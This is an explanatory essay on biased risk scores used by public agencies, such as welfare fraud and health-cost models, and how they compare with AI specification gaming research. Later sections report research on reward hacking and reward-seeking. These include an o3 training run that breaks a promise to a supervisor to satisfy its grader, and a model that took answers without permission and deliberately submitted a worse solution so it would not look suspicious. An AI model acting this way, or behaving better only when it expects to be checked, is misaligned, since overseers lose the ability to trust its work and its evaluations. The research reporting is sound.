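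The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice ruled that a company can't withhold this information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Fraud agencies could use a similar procedure, so that judges could examine a model without showing fraudsters how to evade it.

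A claimant may also win because a system's secrecy makes it unlawful. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for finding possible benefit and tax fraud. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, and the court held that the law didn't provide enough transparency for anyone to check the system. It based the ruling on the right to privacy and didn't have to decide whether SyRI discriminated.

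Late disclosure remains a problem even when an agency eventually publishes a model. CNAF released its new score in January 2026, but two weeks later the claimants still hadn't seen the weights of the version in use when they sued, according to La Quadrature du Net. The claimants therefore asked the court to rule on the new version if their main case failed.

### The case for and against collecting sensitive data

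An agency that records claimants' ethnicity can directly compare selection rates between ethnic groups and check whether a new target narrows the gap. An agency without this data may truthfully report that it found no bias when it had no means of testing for it. Amsterdam could discover that Smart Check treated people differently by nationality only because the city held nationality data and used it for testing.

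But the same records make it easier to discriminate on purpose. The Dutch tax authority used its data on nationality to search for whole groups of claimants. People who have been treated this way have good reason to leave an ethnicity question blank, which makes the data less reliable. The categories can also be too broad to reveal a problem, as when a form groups very different communities under one heading.

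The GDPR bans the processing of data on ethnicity and health, with exceptions. The AI Act adds an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only when using such data is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be adequate. Developers must limit access to the data, must not share them, and must delete them after correcting the bias. France is stricter about ethnic statistics than many countries, which may be why the findings in the CNAF case concern nationality.

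An agency often needs much less data than this debate suggests. A researcher would need to know the ethnicity of only about 175 randomly chosen people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the housing office's gap between 18 and 8 per cent. An independent statistics office could survey them, match the answers to the scores and return only the group totals. Comparing error rates would require more people, because each file would also need a careful review, and so would studying smaller groups such as minority women.

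The law also limits how the agency can correct a gap it finds. If the housing office set a higher threshold for minority claimants, it would treat people differently because of race, and majority claimants could sue for direct discrimination. Re-weighting the training data by ethnicity is less open to that objection, since the finished score applies the same formula to everyone, but its legality is uncertain. Correcting the labels is safer. If staff judge files without seeing names or origins, and the office trains the score on those decisions, it applies one standard to everyone and gets a better measure of what it wanted to find.

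## What research on specification gaming has found

Equality law holds an agency responsible for the gap between what its score predicts and what it wants to find. AI researchers have studied a similar gap, mostly in systems that choose their own actions, such as game-playing programs and chatbots. They are mainly concerned with what happens to the goal as training optimizes a proxy for it more and more strongly.

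Most of this work is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its way of choosing actions, called its policy, to earn more. In a well-known case from 2016, a program learned to steer a boat in a racing game. The designers wanted it to follow the track, but it steered the boat in circles to collect "power-ups" because those earned reward.

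Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, also happens outside reinforcement learning. An automated search for an electronic circuit that would produce its own oscillating signal instead found one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let G(π) be how well a policy π does on the goal, on average, and M(π) how well it does on the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

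M(π′) > M(π) but G(π′) < G(π).

In other words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room that is counted.

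Even that safety depends on the robot having few options. In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may choose at random between actions, with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or either the proxy or the goal is constant.

| Policy | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

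The proxy ranks A, B and C in the same order as the goal, so the pair is unhackable if those are the only policies available. But a system that tosses a coin between A and C scores the average of their values on both the proxy and the goal. Switching from the coin toss to B raises the proxy from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the goal from 1.5 to 1. To rule this out, the proxy would have to match the goal on the relative distances between policies as well as their order.

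The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows that a harmful change exists, not that training would make it, and a pair counts as hackable even if the harm is tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and that a hackable proxy might be safe if a system optimises it only a little. They also show that the result still holds when considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

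### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A proxy that can be gamed can still be useful, and how useful depends on how it goes wrong. The usual starting point is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy, which later writers reworded. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can occur in a school.

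- *Regressional*: the proxy contains some error, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors. The student with the best exam mark probably knows a little less than the mark suggests.
- *Extremal*: a pattern that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Students who revise for longer tend to learn more, but a student who revises for 20 hours a day will be too tired to learn much.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Children with many books at home may get better marks because their parents are well educated, so sending every family a crate of books could achieve little.
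- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. If students learn that an examiner looks for certain phrases, they can memorise the phrases without understanding them.

The boat example is closest to the extremal form. When people play the game normally, points presumably increase with progress around the track, and hardly anyone would think of circling for hours.

### Selecting on a noisy score

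The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and their variances are a and b. Among cases with a proxy value of m, the probability that the goal has the value g is proportional to

e^(−g²/2a) × e^(−(m − g)²/2b).

The first factor reflects how common the goal value g is, and the second how common an error of m − g is. Their product is another normal curve, so its average is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

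−g/a + (m − g)/b = 0, which gives g = a/(a + b) × m.

So on average a fraction a/(a + b) of any score is real and the rest is error. The same fraction applies to the average of everyone above a cutoff:

E[G | M > m] = a/(a + b) × E[M | M > m].

The table uses a standard deviation of 4 for the goal and 3 for the error, so that the fraction is 16/25, or 0.64.

| Cases selected | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation between proxy and goal among those selected |
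|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.63 |
| Top 10% | 8.8 | 5.6 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 13.3 | 8.5 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 16.8 | 10.8 | 0.33 |

Stricter selection on a proxy keeps improving results on the actual goal, though always by less than the proxy suggests. But the proxy becomes worse at distinguishing between the cases that remain. Someone who looked only at the top 1 per cent might conclude that the proxy was nearly useless, even though it had been effective for finding those cases.

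Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this result to normally distributed errors that are correlated with the goal. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, but a weaker condition is enough. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the proxy is positively correlated with the goal before selection, stricter selection keeps raising the goal's average value.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors almost never happen when errors are normally distributed. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases, so extreme scores can consist mostly of error.

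A small change to the last example has a similar effect. Suppose that one case in every thousand gets an extra error of 100, unrelated to the goal, perhaps because someone typed a number in the wrong column. The top 10 per cent of scores still have an average goal of about 5.6, and the top 1 per cent about 7.8. But the top 0.1 per cent are almost exactly the mistyped cases, with an average score of 100 and an average goal of 0, no better than picking people at random. An analyst who had tested only moderate selection might expect stricter selection to work better still. The analyst could notice the problem here by looking at the scores, because the mistyped cases score around 100 and almost no others score above 20.

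Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes by what happens as selection becomes ever stricter.

| Outcome | What happens to the average goal | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy among selected cases tends to zero | Normal goal and normal error |
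| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small |

When the goal and an independent error both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

The strong form is the new result, and it requires the goal and the error to be related in a particular way. In the paper's example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. The average goal above a high cutoff m is then roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now describes the shape of the error's tail. A larger b means extreme errors are rarer, but surprisingly, it also makes the average goal fall faster as the cutoff rises.

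That surprise comes partly from measuring strictness by the cutoff. In the same example, the share of cases above a high cutoff is also roughly (η/m)^(b−1), so the top one in a million cases have an average goal of about one millionth, whatever the shape of the tail. A lighter tail therefore makes little difference in this example to someone with a fixed number of places to fill.

Analysts can use these results to decide what to look for, but not to predict what they will find. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in practice.

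### Why the goal first rises and then falls

In reinforcement learning, a program can discover new behaviour as well as select from existing cases. In early experiments, performance on the goal often improved along with the reward, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings. Training on these rewards led to reward hacking in five of them.

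Gao and colleagues studied the same pattern in language models in 2022. Developers often train a language model on the scores of a second model, called a reward model, which has learned to imitate human ratings. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold standard" reward function and trained reward models to imitate it, so they could check the language model against the gold standard at every stage. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as a curve that rises and then falls, with a less pronounced slope when the reward model is larger or has more training data.

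Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such curves are outside language models. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids in which a program looks for the exit, gave each one a true reward, and made proxies by mixing in a second, random reward. As the program optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it shows that optimising a flawed proxy often causes no fall in the true reward.

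In one geometric explanation, the possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the goal and the proxy each rise steadily in some direction across it. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the goal at first. Then the program reaches a side of the shape and has to change direction.

Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between two jobs, with x hours on the first and y on the second. The goal is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y, with the weights reversed. The robot starts with no hours on either job and always makes the change that improves the proxy fastest.

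| Stage | x | y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hours in use | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While there are spare hours, more work on either job raises both the proxy and the goal. Once all the hours are in use, each extra hour on the first job has to come from the second, so the proxy rises by 1 and the goal falls by 1.

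A less distorted proxy, such as x + 1.5y, would cause no fall in the goal. The robot would turn the other way at the limit and end with all ten hours on the second job, where the goal reaches its maximum of 20. The damage therefore appears when the proxy's error is large enough to send the robot to a different corner, rather than growing smoothly with the error.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. But stopping early can also prevent further improvement. A robot that always stopped when its hours ran out would score 13.3 instead of 10 under the bad proxy, but 16 instead of 20 under the better one.

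### Models that reason about their graders

The program steering the boat did not reason about its reward, but some recent language models write about the process that scores them. Researchers have started to treat this as a separate problem. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it.

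Reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it. A coding model that refrains from cheating on a test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it isn't hacking, and it will behave well only as long as it expects someone to check.

Good behaviour in training can't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit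 promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader, the documents about the grader shouldn't make it more likely to do what the grader supposedly rewards.

The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might have treated the statement as false or the task as a test. They applied the method to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

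| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the rates. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model much more honest, probably because so much of their text was about honesty.

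A second experiment used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

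The o3 results come from one family of models without safety training, so they don't show how the released product behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because it was a training-course project that tested a different model. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks today's models are mostly reward-seekers.

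Other companies' models show signs of it too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The standard remedy for a bad proxy is to train on cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. This may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new cases too.

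### Predicting which behaviour will spread

Researchers have recently begun to ask why training strengthens some behaviours and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments they have mostly made in words.

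*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related idea from population genetics. In the training method it describes, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. The report's formula for how much a behaviour gains from one batch of attempts is

gain = k × p × Ā,

where p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far they score above average, and k is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

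Suppose that attempts with the behaviour score g more than attempts without it. They are then (1 − p)g above the average, and the others are pg below it. The log-odds of the behaviour, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), grow in each batch by

k × p × (1 − p)g + k × (1 − p) × pg = 2kg × p(1 − p).

This is very small when p is close to 0. If g stays the same, a behaviour takes almost four times as many batches to grow from 1 to 2 per cent of attempts as from 10 to 50 per cent. A flaw in the reward may therefore seem harmless for a long time and then matter quite suddenly. If no attempt ever shows the behaviour, training can't strengthen it, however well it would score.

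Developers can also use the formula to forecast misbehaviour. They can measure how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts, estimate how strongly the reward favours it, and change the reward if the forecast is bad. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, forecasts that used both quantities were more accurate than those based on initial frequency alone, and correctly predicted that changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

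Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task, while a trick like circling for power-ups works in one game. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores this with a deliberately simple mathematical model. In the model, however rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in the training tasks makes it dominate by the end. The boundary beyond which it dominates is close to a straight line when starting probability and task variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor.

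## Where specification-gaming research fits these cases and where it does not

Some AI safety researchers class biased public-service scores as specification gaming, usually citing the care-management score that predicted patients' costs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists this score alongside the boat that circled instead of finishing its race and says that "proxy gaming" has perpetuated bias. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) notes that most clear examples of specification gaming come from toy environments, and cites this score as one that harmed real patients.

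### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for this classification runs as follows:

1. The score optimises a proxy.
2. The proxy departs from the goal.
3. Optimisation exploits the gap between them.
4. The resulting harm is therefore specification gaming.

The first premise holds for nearly all the cases, because training fits a model's predictions to a recorded label as closely as possible. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that training a model means improving its result on a chosen measure. The premise fails for the Dutch student-grant profile, which people wrote by hand.

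The second premise is also usually true. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of which facts in medical records best predicted a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, such as accidental injuries and colonoscopies, made no sense as causes. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends partly on who sees a doctor, so the model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

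The premise about exploitation is much weaker. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the link between health costs and illness will tend to collapse once someone uses costs as a proxy, like the link between hitting targets and finishing a boat race. The survey's example from Hanoi in 1902 fits this description well. French officials paid residents for rat tails, which were decent evidence of dead rats until the payments gave people a reason to cut off the tails and let the rats go.

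The hospital score's main error was in the label before training began, so the model didn't have to exploit anything to produce it. The hospital's bills already understated Black patients' illness, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the cost predictions were accurate for every group. A model that predicts costs does best when it matches each bill, and it can't change the bills, whereas the program steering the boat could raise its reward by going somewhere else.

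The cost score fits a broader definition of specification gaming, which a defender of the argument could adopt. Hadshar quotes a widely used one, behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". But a clerk's handwritten list of last year's costliest patients would also fit, if the hospital had asked for that list when it wanted the sickest. A definition this broad covers any case where someone correctly does what was asked but the request didn't match the goal, and research on what happens when a system optimises a proxy harder may be of little use in explaining such cases.

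### Looking for exploitation in each case

A narrower test is whether better optimisation of the proxy made the results worse, or whether using the score distorted the records it relied on.

| Case | Main source of the gap | Did optimising or using the score make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| US care management | Less spending on equally ill Black patients | Not by changing the bills, but the choice of inputs mattered |
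| US tax audits | Predicting whether tax was missing instead of how much | Yes, in a simulation |
| Rotterdam | Past investigations that were not random | Possibly, if cases chosen by the model entered later training data |
| Amsterdam | Officials' opinions used as labels | No evidence that it did |
| Universal Credit advances | Staff refusals used as a sign of fraud | Possibly, since staff decisions feed back into the model |
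| Austria | Using job chances to decide who gets training | No, because the service never fully introduced the score |
| Predictive policing | Recorded crime that depends on patrols | Yes, in simulations |
| Allegheny County | Court removals used as a sign of harm | Not in the audited version, whose data predate the tool |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Past checks, nationality searches and harsh repayment rules | No evidence that it did |
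| Dutch student grants | Criteria that people chose | No, because nobody trained a model |

The tax case fits the argument better than the health case that researchers usually cite. Black and colleagues trained two models to predict whether tax was missing. The more flexible model did better on that proxy but found only half as much tax as the other. This did not require taxpayers to change their behaviour. It is only one comparison of two methods, though, so it doesn't show that every improvement in the classifier would reduce the amount of tax found.

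In most of the other cases, research on measurement explains more than research on specification gaming does. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls the problem target misalignment, meaning that an algorithm predicts something other than what people intended. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) explains the cost score's bias by long-standing racial inequality in US health care. Both accounts focus on something that existed before the model.

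### Better predictions of a biased label

The cost score could not change anyone's bill, but its inputs affected how much of the label's error it reproduced. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a passage that advises analysts to concentrate on the target, on the grounds that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. That is good advice, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the inputs can reduce or increase the bias.

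They illustrate this with an artificial population in which arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and the level of policing in their neighbourhood. All the quantities have a variance of 1. Behaviour and policing each affect arrests with a weight of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. The correlation between past and future arrests is then

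0.4² + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224.

The 0.16 comes from living under the same level of policing both times, and only the 0.064 comes from behaviour. A model that also includes the neighbourhood predicts future arrests best with a weight of 0.37 on policing and 0.08 on past arrests.

| Inputs | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.22 | 0.16 |
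| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Anyone who tested both models on arrests would choose the second, even though it is almost useless for predicting offending. This resembles Goodhart's law, because the second model predicts arrests better by using information about how arrests differ from offending.

Extra inputs can worsen predictions of the goal when labels contain some kinds of error, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that they never increase the average squared error when the label equals the goal plus noise unrelated to any of the inputs. An agency therefore needs to know whether its inputs can predict the errors in its labels.

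Real arrest records can't show whether leaving out the location of an arrest improves predictions of offending, so researchers used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county to simulate who would reoffend under different assumptions. Leaving it out improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and made predictions worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

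For health care, the researchers could check their models against a measure of need. They used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their patient records, and trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that can't get a better label could therefore still improve its score by removing inputs that mostly predict spending. The smaller model left out both past costs and personal characteristics, so the comparison doesn't show how much each omission contributed.

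### How stricter selection widens a gap without gaming

Research on specification gaming also draws attention to how strongly an agency selects on its score. Suppose need follows a standard normal distribution in each of two equally large groups. The proxy equals need in group A but is 0.5 too low for everyone in group B. A service helps everyone whose proxy is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Helped in group A | Helped in group B | A's rate divided by B's | Average need of those helped |
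|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.4 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.7 | 2.47 |

The error in the proxy is 0.5 in every row, and nobody has gamed anything. Even so, members of group A go from being 1.6 times as likely to get help to being 3.7 times as likely. The number of people in group A with a proxy value of m, divided by the number in group B, is

e^(−m²/2) ÷ e^(−(m + 0.5)²/2) = e^(0.5m + 0.125),

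so it grows by about 65 per cent with each extra point.

The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than 2 as the threshold rises, because a service with a high threshold helps very few people. The relative gap also depends on the shape of the distribution. If need followed an exponential distribution, group A's rate would stay 1.65 times group B's at any threshold above zero. With a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, that ratio would fall toward 1 as the threshold rose. An agency that tests a score at one threshold and then raises the threshold should therefore test it again.

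### Whose loss and whose goal

The last column of the table shows a difference between the two fields. Stricter selection steadily raises the average need of the people helped, but it also cuts group B's share of the places from 38 to 21 per cent. Someone who judged the service by average need alone would find no sign of failure. Formal work on specification gaming usually measures the goal as a single average in this way. The same mathematics would apply if an analyst defined the goal as the result for the worse-off group, but someone has to choose that goal, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

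Specification gaming also presupposes an agreed goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's early agenda, studied accidents, or unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that a reward that benefits the organisation deploying a system can be inherently harmful to other people. One of their examples is a lawsuit against Netflix, which had released data for a competition to improve its film recommendations. The claimants said the data exposed subscribers' private viewing records.

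UnitedHealth's defence of its cost score raises the same difficulty. If an insurer wants to find the patients who cost the most, its target matches its intention and there is no mismatch to correct, even though sicker Black patients still miss out. In Rotterdam, people disagreed about whether the city's score was meant to find fraud or any incorrect payment, so they could also disagree about whether it had failed.

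A service may also have several goals. *A Validity Perspective* uses the term "omitted payoff bias" for cases where designers test an algorithm on one goal and it does worse than they expected on the goals combined. Liu and colleagues argue that discussion of the goals should begin before anyone looks at the data. They also argue that predicting cost was not a naive mistake, because hospitals collect much of their data for billing, which makes cost a natural target.

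Bias can belong in AI safety research even if it isn't specification gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed fairness as a related topic, separate from accidents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say that many researchers still treat algorithmic bias as marginal to the field. They define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and want work on bias and work on catastrophic risk to appear at the same conferences. One worry is that this would take attention away from catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not.

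### Limiting optimisation or changing the label

The two ways of describing the problem lead to different remedies. If optimisation causes the damage, an agency should optimise less. Thomas and Uminsky describe one proposal, the quantilizer, which chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. A simple version for a public service would be a lottery among people with high scores.

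In the two-group example, a threshold of 2 gives places to about 1.4 per cent of the population. The table compares that rule with two others that fill the same number of places.

| Rule | Group B's share of places | Average need of those helped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on the biased proxy | 21% | 2.47 |
| Lottery among everyone whose proxy is above 1 | 30% | 1.65 |
| Highest scores after adding 0.5 for group B | 50% | 2.54 |

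The lottery narrows the gap a little but gives many places to people who need them less. Correcting the proxy closes the gap and reaches needier people. But an agency rarely knows the size of the error, and the law may not let it add points for a protected group, so it would have to find a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A lottery also gives the agency records of people it would have passed over had it used the score.

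Other remedies for specification gaming also would not fix the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests capping the reward, which can discourage extreme strategies, but capping the proxy just above 2 would leave the same people over the threshold. It also suggests training a fixed reward function before the system starts interacting with the world, so that the system can't influence it. The hospital score already had an equivalent protection, because billing departments had recorded the costs before anyone trained the model, but protecting a label from tampering doesn't ensure that it is the right label.

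Thomas and Uminsky's advice is more useful here. They recommend using several measures, combining them with first-hand accounts, and involving the people whom a system affects most. Comparing each patient's predicted cost with a count of their chronic conditions would have exposed the hospital's problem. But extra measures help only if their errors differ. Thomas and Uminsky also support their advice with examples from business and public policy, not tests on risk scores.

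### Feedback, and people who adapt to a score

Research on specification gaming applies more directly when a score affects the label it is trained to predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law. Its example is software that shows popular advertisements in larger type, so they attract more clicks and appear even more popular. Patrols that follow crime records create a similar loop. Training a crime forecast on records that its own predictions helped produce can drive it away from the true crime rates, even though it isn't rewarded for finding crime the way a game-playing program is rewarded with points.

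The Universal Credit advances model could develop a similar loop if caseworkers wrongly refuse people from one group and those refusals lead the next version to refer that group more often, resulting in more wrong refusals. The department's randomly chosen control cases limit this but don't correct the caseworkers' mistakes.

Staff may also adapt to a measure. Thomas and Uminsky note that reward hacking usually refers to what an algorithm does internally, whereas they study systems that combine people and algorithms. When England set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or kept patients queuing in ambulances. By official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. In several US states, teachers and principals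 altered pupils' test scores. This could harm honest teachers, because pupils who came from a class with inflated scores then seemed to do worse.

Those officials were responding to ordinary targets, not a learned score. A score could make the damage last longer, because the figures staff distort may become training data. Suppose a welfare office expects caseworkers to find a violation in half of all flagged files. Some might meet the target by recording trivial errors, such as a missing signature. The next model would then learn to flag people who forget to sign forms, and it would appear to work well in the office's statistics.

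Claimants can adapt too. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions keeps much of its model secret because it expects fraudsters to change whatever raises their scores. Honest people may also respond. For example, some parents might avoid treatment at a public clinic if the record can raise their child-protection score. The earlier cases provide little direct evidence of claimants doing either.

Where people do adapt, those with better advice will probably gain most. In the two-group example, members of group A might learn to raise their proxy by 0.3 without becoming needier. At a threshold of 2, the service would then help 4.5 per cent of group A and still only 0.6 per cent of group B, so gaming would roughly double the gap that label bias had created.

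### Agents trained by reward

None of the systems in these cases was an agent that learned to choose its own actions from rewards. If a public body used such agents, for example to decide applications and write to claimants, the research would apply almost without translation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is how much of the reward tracks q. In the standard form of this training, the chance of each response becomes proportional to its starting chance times e^(r/λ). A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

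Suppose a benefits agent can review a complicated application carefully, which leads to the right decision 90 per cent of the time, or quickly, which does so 40 per cent of the time. The reward gives correct decisions a weight of α = 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for a careful review and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64 for a quick one. Before training, the agent reviews 80 per cent of these applications carefully.

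| Training | Careful reviews | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Weak (λ = 1) | 78% | 79% |
| Strong (λ = 0.05) | 35% | 58% |

Developers might not notice the flaw in advance. In simple applications, quick decisions may usually be right, so the reward would seem to predict correctness overall. In the paper's own example, training on human feedback lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

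Here, training itself causes the damage, so limiting optimisation prevents most of it, unlike in the hospital case. More capable agents may be worse. Hadshar cites experiments with flawed rewards in which they departed further from the intended goal.

The harm could still fall on one group. Complicated applications might make up a tenth of the total and come mainly from people with irregular jobs or foreign documents. Strong training would then cut these applicants' chance of a correct decision from 80 to 58 per cent, but overall accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points. An authority that watched the average might dismiss that as noise.

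Fairness research can in turn help the developers of such agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes monitoring in which a system that is inexpensive to run watches a model's outputs and passes only the most suspicious ones to full review. If an authority retrained its agent only on those reviewed cases, it would have selective labels, as Rotterdam did. Also reviewing some randomly chosen decisions would help show what the first system had missed.

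Audits would also be harder to trust if an agent trained by reward replaced a fixed score. A fixed score is the same for the same file whether or not anyone is checking. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that an agent trained by reward may act on its beliefs about what its grader wants, so it might handle test applications more carefully than real ones. An authority would need to re-examine ordinary decisions that the agent had no reason to expect anyone to check.
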